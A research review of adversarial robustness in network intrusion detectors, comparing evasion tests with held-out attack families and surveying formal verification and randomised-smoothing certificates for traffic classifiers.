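Zaro used the corrected release of CIC-IDS2017 and grouped its attacks into six families: denial of service (DoS), distributed denial of service (DDoS, which uses many machines at once), port scans, password guessing, botnet traffic and web attacks. The largest family is DoS, with 171,634 flows, and the smallest is web attacks, with 104.

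The four detectors were a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network (1D-CNN) and a small FT-Transformer, which applies the attention mechanism used in language models to tables of features. Zaro set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate sample of harmless flows. Without a fixed false-positive rate, a detector can catch new attacks by flagging a lot of traffic. *Jev-IDS* (2026) reports a random forest that was trained on very few labelled examples and caught every novel attack, but only 59.8% of its alerts were real.

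In the first test, an attacker alters known attacks. The attacker is allowed to change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the number, size and timing of the packets it sends. The server's replies, the control flags and the protocol stay fixed. Zaro tried six ways of choosing the changes.

| Method | How it chooses the changes | Detectors attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | Raises or lowers each feature at random | All |
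| Fast gradient sign method | Follows the gradient of a surrogate network | All |
| Projected gradient descent, transferred | Takes ten smaller steps on the surrogate | All |
| Projected gradient descent, white-box | Uses the detector's own gradient | The two neural networks |
| Score search | Changes one feature at a time and keeps any change that lowers the detector's score | All |
| Tree search | Reads the thresholds inside the trees and tries values on either side of them | Random forest and XGBoost |

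Zaro put the features on a logarithmic scale, so the perturbation budget limits how many times larger or smaller a feature can become. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and 0.5 lets the attacker multiply it by about five. Zaro considered 0.5 too large to be realistic and kept it as a stress test.

In the second test, a held-out family test, Zaro retrained each detector without one of the six attack families, reset the threshold, and measured how much of the missing family it caught. Zaro left out every attack of the same type, whereas Campos had left out single campaigns. Zaro ran both tests five times with different random seeds, which changed the data samples and the models' starting parameters.

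### Robust detectors that miss new attacks

The table shows average detection rates over the five runs. The figure for altered attacks is the lowest rate from any method with a budget of up to 0.2.

| Detector | Known attacks, unaltered | Known attacks, altered | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
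| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The robustness score is 24 to 72 percentage points too high as an estimate of how well a detector finds new attacks. It is also a poor guide to choosing a detector. XGBoost and the random forest did equally well on altered attacks, but the random forest caught nearly twice as much of the unseen families. The FT-Transformer beat the 1D-CNN on altered attacks but did slightly worse on unseen ones. The tree models beat the neural networks on both tests, but four detectors are too few to establish a correlation between the two scores.

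The gap between detection of altered attacks and detection of unseen families, which measure different things, depends partly on the budget. At a budget of 0.5, the score search cut the 1D-CNN's detection of altered attacks to 18.7%, below its 25.8% for unseen families.

The averages also conceal large differences between families.

| Held-out family | Test flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
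|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

The simple average gives 32 web attacks as much weight as 5,000 DoS flows. If every flow counts equally, the random forest's result rises to 85.1% and XGBoost's to 70.0%, because the tree models detect the large DoS and DDoS families well. Every detector still scores at least 14 points lower on unseen attacks than on altered ones.

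### A picture of the decision boundary

In a simplified example, each flow is a point on a plot, with packets per second on the horizontal axis and packet size on the vertical axis. Harmless flows spread over the left side, and floods form a tight cluster far to the right. A model trained on these two groups needs only a vertical line to separate them, say at 1,000 packets per second.

An attacker who slows a flood from 5,000 packets per second to 2,500 moves it closer to the model's boundary but not across it, so the model still detects the flood. A password-guessing attack that sends 15 packets per second falls among the harmless flows. Nothing in its training gave the model a reason to draw a boundary there, so it misses all the password guessing.

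Altering a known attack therefore tests how far that attack is from an existing boundary, while leaving a family out of training tests whether the model has a boundary in the right place at all. Zaro also blended the features of attacks from two different families, in proportions from 30:70 to 70:30. The detectors caught 70.6% to 94.8% of these blends, and most of them caught a far smaller share of the unseen families. A blend lies between two clusters that the model was trained on, so it is also a poor substitute for a new attack.

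The map helps explain why some results varied so much between runs, although real models use 82 features and have much more complicated boundaries. The FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and less than 26% in the other three. Flows in the same family are often nearly identical, so a small shift in the boundary can move almost the whole cluster to the other side. Whether a detector caught a new family depended partly on which other flows happened to be in its training sample.

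Whether an attack family counts as new also depends on how the researcher groups the attacks. Every detector caught unseen DDoS attacks, probably because the training data still included DoS attacks, which look similar. But the neural networks trained on DDoS missed about 96% of DoS flows, possibly because the region they learned from DDoS was too narrow to include DoS.

### Were the altered attacks too weak?

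For the tree models, Zaro ruled this out with an exact search, which either finds a permitted change that evades the detector or proves that none exists. The search covered a sample of up to 200 flows per family in each run. At a budget of 0.2, it proved that at least 99.8% of the sampled flows could not evade the random forest, and 100.0% after rounding could not evade XGBoost. At 0.5, the proofs covered 98.8% of the flows for the random forest and 99.3% for XGBoost.

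These proofs apply only to changes in the 42 permitted features. Zaro suspects that the trees rely heavily on the other 40, such as the server's replies and the control flags, but did not test this. If so, the trees are robust here because the attacker can't change the features that matter most. The experiment had no exact search for the neural networks, so a better attack might lower their scores. That would narrow the gap without making the networks any better at detecting new attacks.

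The altered flows also contained inconsistent values, such as a sending rate that no longer equalled bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight such arithmetic identities, all of which held for every original test flow. On average, each identity failed in between 74% and 93% of the altered flows, depending on the method and budget.

Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The worst-case detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 stayed at 99.8% for both tree models under the attacks in this comparison. It rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for the 1D-CNN and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for the FT-Transformer. The inconsistent feature values in the earlier attacks therefore had not produced the result. Zaro did not generate packets, so even the flows with recalculated features might be impossible on a real network.

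### Detectors designed for the unfamiliar

For comparison, Zaro also tested two anomaly detectors, to which every attack is new. One was an autoencoder and the other an isolation forest, which looks for flows that a few random splits can separate from the rest. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the autoencoder caught 4.6% of attacks on average and the isolation forest 10.5%. To raise an alert, an attack had to look stranger than about 99% of harmless flows, and plenty of harmless flows look strange too. However, the isolation forest caught 61.0% of port scans, more than any supervised detector caught when trained without port scans.

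Zaro also retrained the two tree models to classify attacks by type and to flag any flow that they could not confidently classify as harmless. This is a simple form of open-set recognition, which allows for classes missing from the training data. Average detection of held-out families fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest and rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost. Nearly all of XGBoost's improvement came from the botnet family, where detection rose from 20.6% to 89.9%. That improvement may not be reliable, because the family has only 221 test flows per run and its results were unstable throughout.

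In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) report better results with a method called CLAD. It trains a neural network to place harmless flows close together and known attacks far from them. The detector then flags any flow that lands far from the centre of the harmless group. Known attacks help the network learn what harmless traffic looks like, but the method doesn't depend on new attacks resembling old ones.

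They tested it on Lycos2017, which has the same kinds of attack as CIC-IDS2017, and left two classes, Heartbleed and SQL injection, out of training. Heartbleed exploits a flaw that exposes a server's memory, and SQL injection inserts database commands into a web request. The table shows each detector's false-positive rate when it catches 95% of the attacks, so lower is better.

| Held-out attack | CLAD | Ordinary neural network | Autoencoder |
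|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 0.7% | 99.4% | 2.3% |
| SQL injection | 0.3% | 0.6% | 34.7% |

The ordinary network scored Heartbleed as safer than almost all the harmless traffic, so lowering its threshold would not have helped. CLAD could have caught 95% of either attack within Zaro's 1% limit. But SQL injection was not a new family by Zaro's standard, because the training data still included other attacks on websites. That may be why the ordinary network also did well on it. Wilkie and colleagues' result is promising, but it does not show that CLAD would close the gap, because they did not hold out port scans or password guessing, the large families on which Zaro's detectors did worst.

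### A high AUROC and 90% of port scans missed

When XGBoost was trained without port scans, its AUROC on them was high, at 0.949, but it detected only about 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Both numbers are correct. A scan scores higher than 94.9% of harmless flows on average, but it has to score higher than 99% of them to trigger an alert.

Buyers who compare detectors by AUROC can also choose the wrong one. XGBoost's AUROC averaged 0.966 over the six held-out families and the random forest's averaged 0.963, but the random forest caught 76.2% of the attacks and XGBoost only 40.2%. The isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.883 on DDoS but caught almost none of it. Zaro recommends reporting detection of unseen families at a fixed, realistic false-positive rate, with the result of each run.

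### Later traffic and a second dataset

The main experiment split known attacks at random. To see how much the random split mattered, Zaro trained three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the latest 30%. Zaro left out the FT-Transformer because the computer had no graphics processor.

| Detector | Known attacks, altered | Held-out families | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
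| Random forest | 98.5% | 69.6% | 28.9 |
| XGBoost | 98.2% | 37.2% | 61.0 |
| 1D-CNN | 80.3% | 18.2% | 62.1 |

All the detection rates fell, and the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%, but the gap hardly changed. This is a mild test of ageing, since the whole dataset covers only five days.

Zaro then repeated the main experiment on a sample of the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three detectors and three runs.

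| Detector | Known attacks, altered | Held-out families | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8% | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| XGBoost | 99.1% | 71.0% | 28.1 |
| 1D-CNN | 96.3% | 28.5% | 67.9 |

The gap appeared again, but it was much smaller for XGBoost. The biggest change was in password guessing. When this family was left out of training, XGBoost caught 4.2% of it in the 2017 data and 100% in the 2018 data, even though the attacks in the two datasets are largely the same. The detection rate for a held-out family therefore depends on the dataset as well as the detector.

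Zaro trained the neural networks for only ten passes through the data, so larger or better-trained networks might do better. None of the detectors had adversarial training, which might make them more robust. It is unknown whether such training would also help with new attack families.

### Held-out families and real zero-day attacks

Papers on intrusion detection often call an attack family missing from training a "zero-day" attack. In security practice, the term means an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed 937 records of such flaws and found that the novelty usually lay in the flaw, not in what the attackers did with it. In the Log4Shell attacks of 2021, for example, intruders used a previously unknown flaw in a common logging tool, but their aim of running commands on someone else's server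 was very old.

The catalogues they used list only exploited flaws, so a new kind of behaviour that needed no new flaw would not have appeared in them. Their distinction still limits what can be predicted from Zaro's numbers. A real zero-day attack may be easier to catch than a held-out family if it continues with port scans or password guessing that the detector already recognises, or harder if the break-in looks like ordinary traffic. Jibunoh and colleagues put Heartbleed among the attacks that look like ordinary traffic, although CLAD and several anomaly detectors easily separated it from harmless traffic in Wilkie and colleagues' data.

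### A random forest that collapsed

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested three models in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. Their random forest was the most accurate on ordinary traffic but by far the worst under the smallest attack they tried. Zaro's random forest, by contrast, was almost impossible to evade within the permitted changes.

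They used the ACI-IoT-2023 dataset, which Nack, McKenzie and Bastian (2024) recorded over five days in an emulated home with smart devices. The models had to sort flows into 12 classes, one of them harmless. The other two models were an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and a network that the paper calls a CNN, although its layers are fully connected, not convolutional. The table shows accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD).

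| Model | No attack | FGSM, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.01 | PGD, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| "CNN" | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |

Raj and colleagues blame the way a decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. A tiny change that crosses the threshold can send a flow down a different branch. They recommend their CNN for use on real networks.

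But Zaro's forest also uses thresholds, and it faced a much stronger attack, an exact search run on the forest itself. Raj and colleagues computed their changes against the CNN and then gave the altered flows to the forest. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi also found a random forest stable on CIC-IDS2017. Thresholds alone can't explain the collapse, so the cause is more likely to be differences between the Raj and Zaro experiments.

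| | Zaro | Raj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | ACI-IoT-2023 |
| Features the attacker may change | 42 of 82 | All 30, including flow ID, ports, protocol and timestamp |
| What the budget limits | Change relative to the feature's size | Change in standard deviations |
| Attacks on the forest | Transferred attacks, two direct searches and an exact search | Transferred attacks only |
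| Measure | Attacks flagged at 1% false positives | Accuracy over 12 classes |

The timestamp is the most suspicious difference. The download page for the Army Cyber Institute's *ACI IoT Network Traffic Dataset 2023* includes timesheets of the attacks, and a model that has learned when each attack ran can classify flows almost without using their other features. If the flows were spread evenly over the five days, one standard deviation would be about 35 hours, and a budget of 0.01 would move a flow by about 21 minutes. That could be enough to move it outside the period of an attack. A detector that relied on these periods would be useless against later attacks anyway, because they would happen on different dates.

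*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) shows that tree models learn this shortcut when it is available. In its smart-device dataset, each type of attack ran in its own period. Adding timestamps to the features raised the random forest's F1 score, averaged over attack and harmless traffic, from 92.6% to 97.4%, while a neural network's score fell from 92.6% to 84.1%. If the same happened in Raj and colleagues' experiment, it would explain both their forest's near-perfect accuracy and why small changes hurt it more than they hurt the neural networks.

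Under the smallest FGSM attack, the forest had an accuracy of 26.8% and a weighted F1 of 0.116. A model that called every flow harmless would score almost the same (26.9% and about 0.114), because harmless flows make up 26.9% of the test set. The forest may therefore have classified nearly every altered attack as harmless, as one would expect if the changes had moved the attacks out of their usual periods. This is uncertain, because Raj and colleagues also report that the forest's classification of harmless traffic had essentially failed.

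Raj and colleagues' smallest budget, 0.01, is not comparable to Zaro's 0.2 either, because the two use different scales. If flow durations have a standard deviation of 30 seconds, a budget of 0.01 allows a change of 0.3 seconds. That is trivial for a one-minute download, but it makes a scan lasting a thousandth of a second about 300 times longer. The change could also make the duration negative. Zaro's scale allows a typical feature to roughly double at most and keeps it within the range seen in training.

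The choice of measure probably matters less. Accuracy over 12 classes counts mistaking one type of scan for another as an error, even though an analyst would still get an alert. That could exaggerate the damage to the neural networks, but it would not explain the forest's result if the forest really classified almost everything as harmless.

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, reports a result between the two. Alatawi made altered attacks against a surrogate network, without packet-level constraints, and tested 15 models on them. The random forest's detection rate fell from 97% to 65%, but the 65% includes unaltered attacks. The sizes of the two groups imply that it caught only about 29% of the altered ones. By the same calculation, LightGBM, another method that combines many decision trees, caught about 75%. The two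 tree models differed widely in the same experiment, which is more evidence against the view that tree models in general are vulnerable.

Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, tested no defences and altered flows in ways that would produce broken packets. These limits make their recommendation of the CNN hard to justify, especially as its accuracy also fell below 30% at the largest budget. Their measure of "certified" robustness doesn't support the recommendation either, because it is the average distance between flows of the same class and doesn't involve the model. A more useful check would be to retrain the forest without the flow ID, ports and timestamp and repeat the attack. If the forest then stayed accurate, the collapse would be due to those features. If it still failed, the next step would be to change the scale of the budget.

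## Mathematical proofs of robustness for traffic classifiers

Zaro's exact search could determine whether any permitted change would fool a tree model, but the experiment had no such search for the neural networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a formal proof covers every input in a stated region, whereas a test checks only one input.

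The toy detector used earlier to explain gradient attacks shows the difference between testing and proof. It computes z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 and flags a flow if z is above 0. The attack flow at (0.7, 0.4) has z = 1.0. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. Even if the detector flagged a million altered flows, those tests alone could not rule out that another would get through. The formula can, because z is lowest where x₁ is as small as possible and x₂ is as large as possible. That point is (0.6, 0.5), where z is 0.4, so the detector flags every flow the attacker can produce. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, no proof is possible, because the altered flow from the earlier example, (0.5, 0.6), has z = −0.2 and is not flagged.

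That proof is local because it covers only the neighbourhood of one recorded flow, whereas a global proof covers a whole class of traffic. For example, the rule might be that every flow with x₁ of at least 0.8 and x₂ of at most 0.5 is an attack. The lowest z in that class is 4 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.2, so the toy detector classifies every flow in the class as an attack, including flows unlike any recorded.

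### A rule about port scans

*Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* (Flood, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) proved global rules for neural networks. The detectors use the size, delay, flags and direction of each of the first packets in a flow, along with the protocol and the time since the last flow between the same two addresses. For ten packets, that makes 42 numbers, all scaled to between 0 and 1. The team left out averages and standard deviations because they depend on other features and are hard to constrain.

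They began with scans by nmap, a common scanning tool. A basic nmap scan opens many short connections in quick succession, with packets of predictable sizes. Their rule is that a flow must count as malicious if it starts soon after the previous one between the same machines and its first three packets are close to the usual sizes. In symbols,

One robustness property for a traffic classifier N is ∀x: (t ≤ T) ∧ (a₁ ≤ s₁ ≤ b₁) ∧ (a₂ ≤ s₂ ≤ b₂) ∧ (a₃ ≤ s₃ ≤ b₃) ⇒ N(x) = malicious. The property holds if N classifies every input x as malicious whenever t is at most T and s₁, s₂ and s₃ each fall within their given bounds.

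Here x is any flow, t is the time since the previous flow, s₁ to s₃ are the sizes of the first three packets, and N(x) is the network's classification. T and the a's and b's are limits the team chose. The rule doesn't restrict the flags, directions or delays, so the network must classify the flow correctly whatever their values.

The team wrote such rules in Vehicle, a language for stating what a neural network must do, and passed them to a solver called Marabou. Marabou searches for a counterexample, which is a flow that meets the rule's conditions but that the network classifies as harmless. If none exists, Marabou has proved the rule. Each hidden unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once Marabou has fixed which units do which, the network reduces to linear equations that it can solve exactly. These networks have 384 hidden units, far too many to try every combination, so Marabou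 calculates the range of values each unit can take and uses it to rule out most combinations.

Flood and colleagues used counterexamples in two ways. During training, they ran projected gradient descent inside the region each rule describes, found flows the network misclassified, and added them to the training data with the label the rule required. While writing the rules, they also inspected the counterexamples the solver returned. When one described impossible traffic, such as a flow with a negative duration, they narrowed the rule to exclude it. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds of this. Excluding impossible flows doesn't weaken the guarantee, provided a person correctly judges which flows are impossible.

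### Provable only after adversarial training

Marabou could not prove any of the port-scan properties for a network with ordinary training, even after the team tightened the limits. After adversarial training, Marabou proved the port-scan rule, and the network had a perfect F1 score on scans that the team had generated. That score is weak evidence because basic scans are nearly identical. The earlier failure is more informative because it shows that ordinary training had not taught the network even a simple description of a basic attack.

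The team then trained detectors on denial-of-service attacks from CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and on new floods with varied page sizes and bandwidths. Attack and harmless flows were equally common.

| Detector | F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | F1 on generated floods |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, ordinary training | 0.558 | 0.562 |
| LUCID | 0.542 | 0.547 |
| Neural network, trained on the rules | 0.911 | 0.952 |

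The first two rows again show the usual collapse in performance on unfamiliar data. To test whether any kind of robustness would have prevented it, the team trained another network to resist changes of up to 0.1 around each training flow and verified that it did so. Its F1 score on the test data was only 0.579, so the improvement came from the content of the rules.

The rules mostly concern the gap between a flow and the previous one. Training on them added many artificial attacks with short gaps and harmless flows with long ones, so the network learned to rely on the gap. This helped it detect password guessing, which also involves repeated connections. A network trained only on denial-of-service traffic and its rules scored 0.887 on password guessing against SSH, a remote login service, compared with 0.446 after ordinary training. Marabou could also prove that this network follows a rule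 about password guessing, although the network was not trained on that rule. The rule covers only rapid guessing, so it does not apply to an intruder who tries one password an hour.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, Flood (2025) adds that accuracy on the training data fell from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96. Flood suspects that the original figure reflected overfitting, which is plausible because the ordinary network did so badly elsewhere. Still, with equal numbers of attack and harmless flows, an F1 of 0.952 is compatible with any false-positive rate from zero to about 10%. At the upper end, the detector would be unusable on a busy network, regardless of any proof of its robustness.

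### What the proofs cost and how much traffic they cover

Rules with alternatives take a lot of computation to check. Each packet travels either in or out, so a rule that must hold for every pattern of directions in ten packets has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. Flood and colleagues kept only four common patterns, which reduced the number of checks to 16 but covered only about 60% of the malicious training data.

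They also counted how much of the recorded traffic met the conditions of their rules.

| Traffic | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Denial-of-service attacks covered by any attack rule | 99.9% | 100% |
| Denial-of-service attacks covered by a proved rule | 65.6% | 82.8% |
| SSH password guessing covered by a proved rule | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Harmless flows covered by the denial-of-service detector's rule for harmless traffic | 7.1% | 2.2% |

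The proofs cover most of the floods but hardly any of the harmless traffic. The team points out that the rules for harmless traffic were meant to describe only certain kinds, such as ordinary web requests. That explanation is fair, but the operator still has almost no guarantee against false alarms.

A solver also doesn't check whether a rule is sensible. Taken literally, one published rule makes every flow malicious unless it begins like a normal web connection, so even a harmless name look-up would count as malicious. Another requires the verdict "benign" for a web flood, presumably a misprint for "malicious". If the team had given Marabou the misprinted version, a proof would have guaranteed that the detector missed those floods.

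Larger networks take much longer to verify. Marabou took 41 seconds to prove one rule for a network with about 44,000 parameters and almost five and a half hours for a network with 2.8 million. The number of parameters increased 65-fold, while the time increased 480-fold. LUCID's architecture prevented Marabou from verifying it.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids this limit because it needs only the labels a model outputs, not access to its internals. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) developed it for images. For a detector with two possible labels, it works as follows.

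1. Make many copies of a flow and add random noise to every feature, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the detector on each copy.
3. Return the majority verdict, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets it.
4. Calculate the radius r = σΦ⁻¹(p). No change shorter than r can reverse the majority verdict.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64.

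Altering a flow moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary with all the "harmless" verdicts on the far side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that no other arrangement lets the attacker change the verdict with a smaller move. If 90% of the copies are on the near side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, or 0.64 for a standard deviation of 0.5. A move of 0.3 towards the boundary leaves 75% of the copies on the near side, so the verdict stays the same. A move of 0.64 leaves exactly half, and any larger move changes the verdict.

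The radius limits the overall size of a change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature. An attacker could reach a radius of 0.64 by changing one feature by 0.64 or 100 features by 0.064 each.

In practice, the certifier has to estimate p. If 9,000 out of 10,000 copies get the same verdict, then p is at least 0.89 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius falls slightly to 0.61. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, unlike a proof from a correct solver. The certificate also applies only to the majority vote, so an operator who wants certified verdicts has to run the detector thousands of times per flow.

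### Noise fitted to traffic features

Adding the same noise to every feature makes sense for pixels, which all measure the same thing. In traffic data, a change of 0.05 might be trivial for a flow's duration but decisive for its packet count. Boundary-adaptive randomised smoothing, the 2023 method presented in *BARS*, therefore learns a different amount of noise for each feature. If feature i gets noise with standard deviation wᵢ, its radius is

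rᵢ = wᵢΦ⁻¹(p).

With p = 0.9, a feature with w = 0.5 has a radius of 0.64, and one with w = 0.05 has a radius of 0.064. These limits apply when only one feature changes. When several change at once, none can change by its full radius, and the certified region is an ellipsoid.

The method keeps the detector fixed and adjusts the noise until the copies gather near the detector's boundary. This moves misclassified copies back towards the correct side and correctly classified copies towards the wrong side. A second step scales all the noise up or down until the average radius on the training data stops growing. The more elaborate version of BARS also changes the shape of the noise so that it no longer follows a bell curve.

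Researchers at Tsinghua University tested BARS on the drift detector CADE, the traffic classifier ACID and Kitsune. The table shows the radius averaged over features and flows, with misclassified flows counted as zero.

| Detector and traffic | Same noise for all features | Noise scaled per feature | Noise scaled and reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, harmless | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 |
| CADE, harmless | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
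| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 |
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 |

Fitting the noise clearly enlarges the average radius, but the radius for one feature can still be small. A region with radii of 0.1 and 1.9 has the same average radius as one with two radii of 1.0, yet an attacker could leave the first region by changing one feature by 0.2.

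BARS doesn't certify traffic that Kitsune flags as abnormal, so Kitsune's certificates cover only harmless packets. They show that small changes to these packets won't cause a false alarm, but they don't show that Kitsune will still detect an attack after similar changes. The CADE and ACID results do include attacks.

The last column needs more caution than the others. When BARS only scales the noise, the noise stays the same however the attacker alters the flow. But the theorem for reshaped noise compares the original flow with an altered flow whose noise depends on the alteration. A defender doesn't know what the attacker changed, so it is hard to see how a working detector could use that guarantee. The middle column is a safer measure of what BARS certified, and its results are still better than those for uniform noise in every row.

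BARS took about 20 seconds on a sample of 1,000 Kitsune inputs, while one solver-based method took nearly four hours. The solver-based method was slower partly because it had to repeat its calculation for 100 region sizes.

The team also used the fitted noise to retrain ACID and then attacked its class for FTP password guessing, changing every feature by up to 0.2. The success rate of projected gradient descent fell from 100% to 40%, but that of an attack using a generative model fell only from 100% to 85%. Changing every feature by 0.2 goes far outside regions of the size in the table, so these evasions are consistent with the certificates. They show that such regions may cover only a small part of a plausible attack.

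### Properties that hold for every input

Local certificates are also less useful when traffic changes, because they cover only inputs close to the samples that were checked. *PROTECTION* (Ibadulla and Asad, 2026) uses a solver to check that small changes to each training sample leave the detector's output well away from the decision boundary. It passes any sample that fails to another classifier, and repeats this until every sample has one that passes. But the detector has to classify later traffic, and an attacker may choose inputs that are unlike anything in training.

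*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) gives this reason for training classifiers to satisfy properties that hold for every possible input. It defines five such properties, including these three.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen feature, with the others fixed, never lowers the score |
| Stability | Changing a chosen feature to any value moves the score by at most a constant c |
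| High confidence | If the classifier is very sure that an item is malicious, no change to the cheap features makes it harmless |

"Cheap" features are ones an attacker can change with little time, effort or money. On Twitter, for example, an account with many followers costs more than one with few. If a classifier's spam score can only fall as the number of followers rises, a spammer must spend money to look legitimate.

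The team's training method resembles the loop that Flood and colleagues used. One of the team's examples is a detector for web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers. The detector uses the number of background processes ("web workers") a page runs, and a higher number should never make the page look safer. A solver found that the detector scored a page with three workers as safer than an otherwise identical page with one. The training algorithm then adjusted the detector with the added condition that the three-worker page could not score as safer, and the solver checked again. These steps repeat until the solver finds no counterexample.

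A classifier for Twitter spam accounts that satisfied all five properties had a detection rate 5.4% lower than an ordinary XGBoost model and a false-positive rate 0.1% higher. These losses are modest, but Chen and colleagues tested only web pages and Twitter data. A similar property for network traffic might be that padding a packet never lowers a flow's attack score. Their method could in principle enforce this, but harmless traffic can also contain padding, so the effect on false alarms could be quite different.

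### Errors in the certifiers

A proof also depends on the program that produces it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found serious errors in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. That certifier calculates an upper limit, L, on how fast the gap between two of the network's output scores can change as the input changes. It certifies a verdict against changes of length ε if the winning score leads every other score by more than εL. With a lead of 3 and L = 2, the verdict is safe for any change shorter than 1.5. If the program wrongly calculates L as 0.2, it will certify the verdict for any change shorter than 15.

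Tobler and colleagues caused this kind of error by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of a network and doubling those in the next. This barely changed the network's sensitivity but made the certifier's L far too small. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the certifier reported that 98.42% were correctly classified and robust to changes of length 1.58. The team then found adversarial examples of that size for 8,682 of the certified images.

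They found two more flaws. The certifier approved any verdict with equal output scores, however large the change to the input, and an attacker who knows the network can search for an input that produces equal scores. Rounding errors could also make L come out as zero when the weights were tiny. Even without these flaws, the certifier's method of estimating L did not guarantee a value large enough to be safe.

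Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its own code. They used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in the certifier, though they acknowledge that some rounding problems remain elsewhere. Their tests used image classifiers and are not evidence that Marabou or BARS has the same faults. But someone could publish a traffic classifier with a false certificate, and a buyer who checked it with the faulty certifier would wrongly confirm it. Running ordinary attacks inside the certified region is a sensible precaution, since a single success would prove the certificate wrong.

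### Do the certified regions contain real attacks?

Even a correct certificate may not cover the changes an attacker would make. Suppose a detector reads the sizes of a flow's first six packets and divides each size by 1,500 bytes, and an attacker inserts one 100-byte dummy packet before the fourth.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size in bytes | 52 | 52 | 40 | 300 | 40 | 1,500 |
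| Size after insertion | 52 | 52 | 40 | 100 | 300 | 40 |
| Change on the detector's scale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.97 |

The attacker sent only one small extra packet, but the change has a length of about 1.0, well outside the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example. The ball of radius 0.64 also includes flows that no network could carry, such as those with negative packet sizes. These problems are the main objection to certificates based on distance, and NetMasquerade, which inserts dummy packets, succeeded against a defence that certified small regions.

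*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies traffic classifiers against the changes that attackers actually make. It smooths a classifier with random padding, delays and inserted packets, and derives a certified region that covers all three together. Yan and colleagues tested six classifiers on two datasets against three attacks, including Amoeba. They report much stronger guarantees than BARS gave, with very little loss on ordinary traffic. They also combined certified classifiers with anomaly detectors, so that an attacker's small changes may stay inside the certified region and large ones may look abnormal. They report that this combination defended well against both weak and strong versions of the attacks.

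Malware detectors have a similar problem, because programs also change in discrete steps. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) notes that smoothing methods designed for images don't directly handle the structured features of programs. It lists several attempts to adapt them, including one that smooths a file in chunks.

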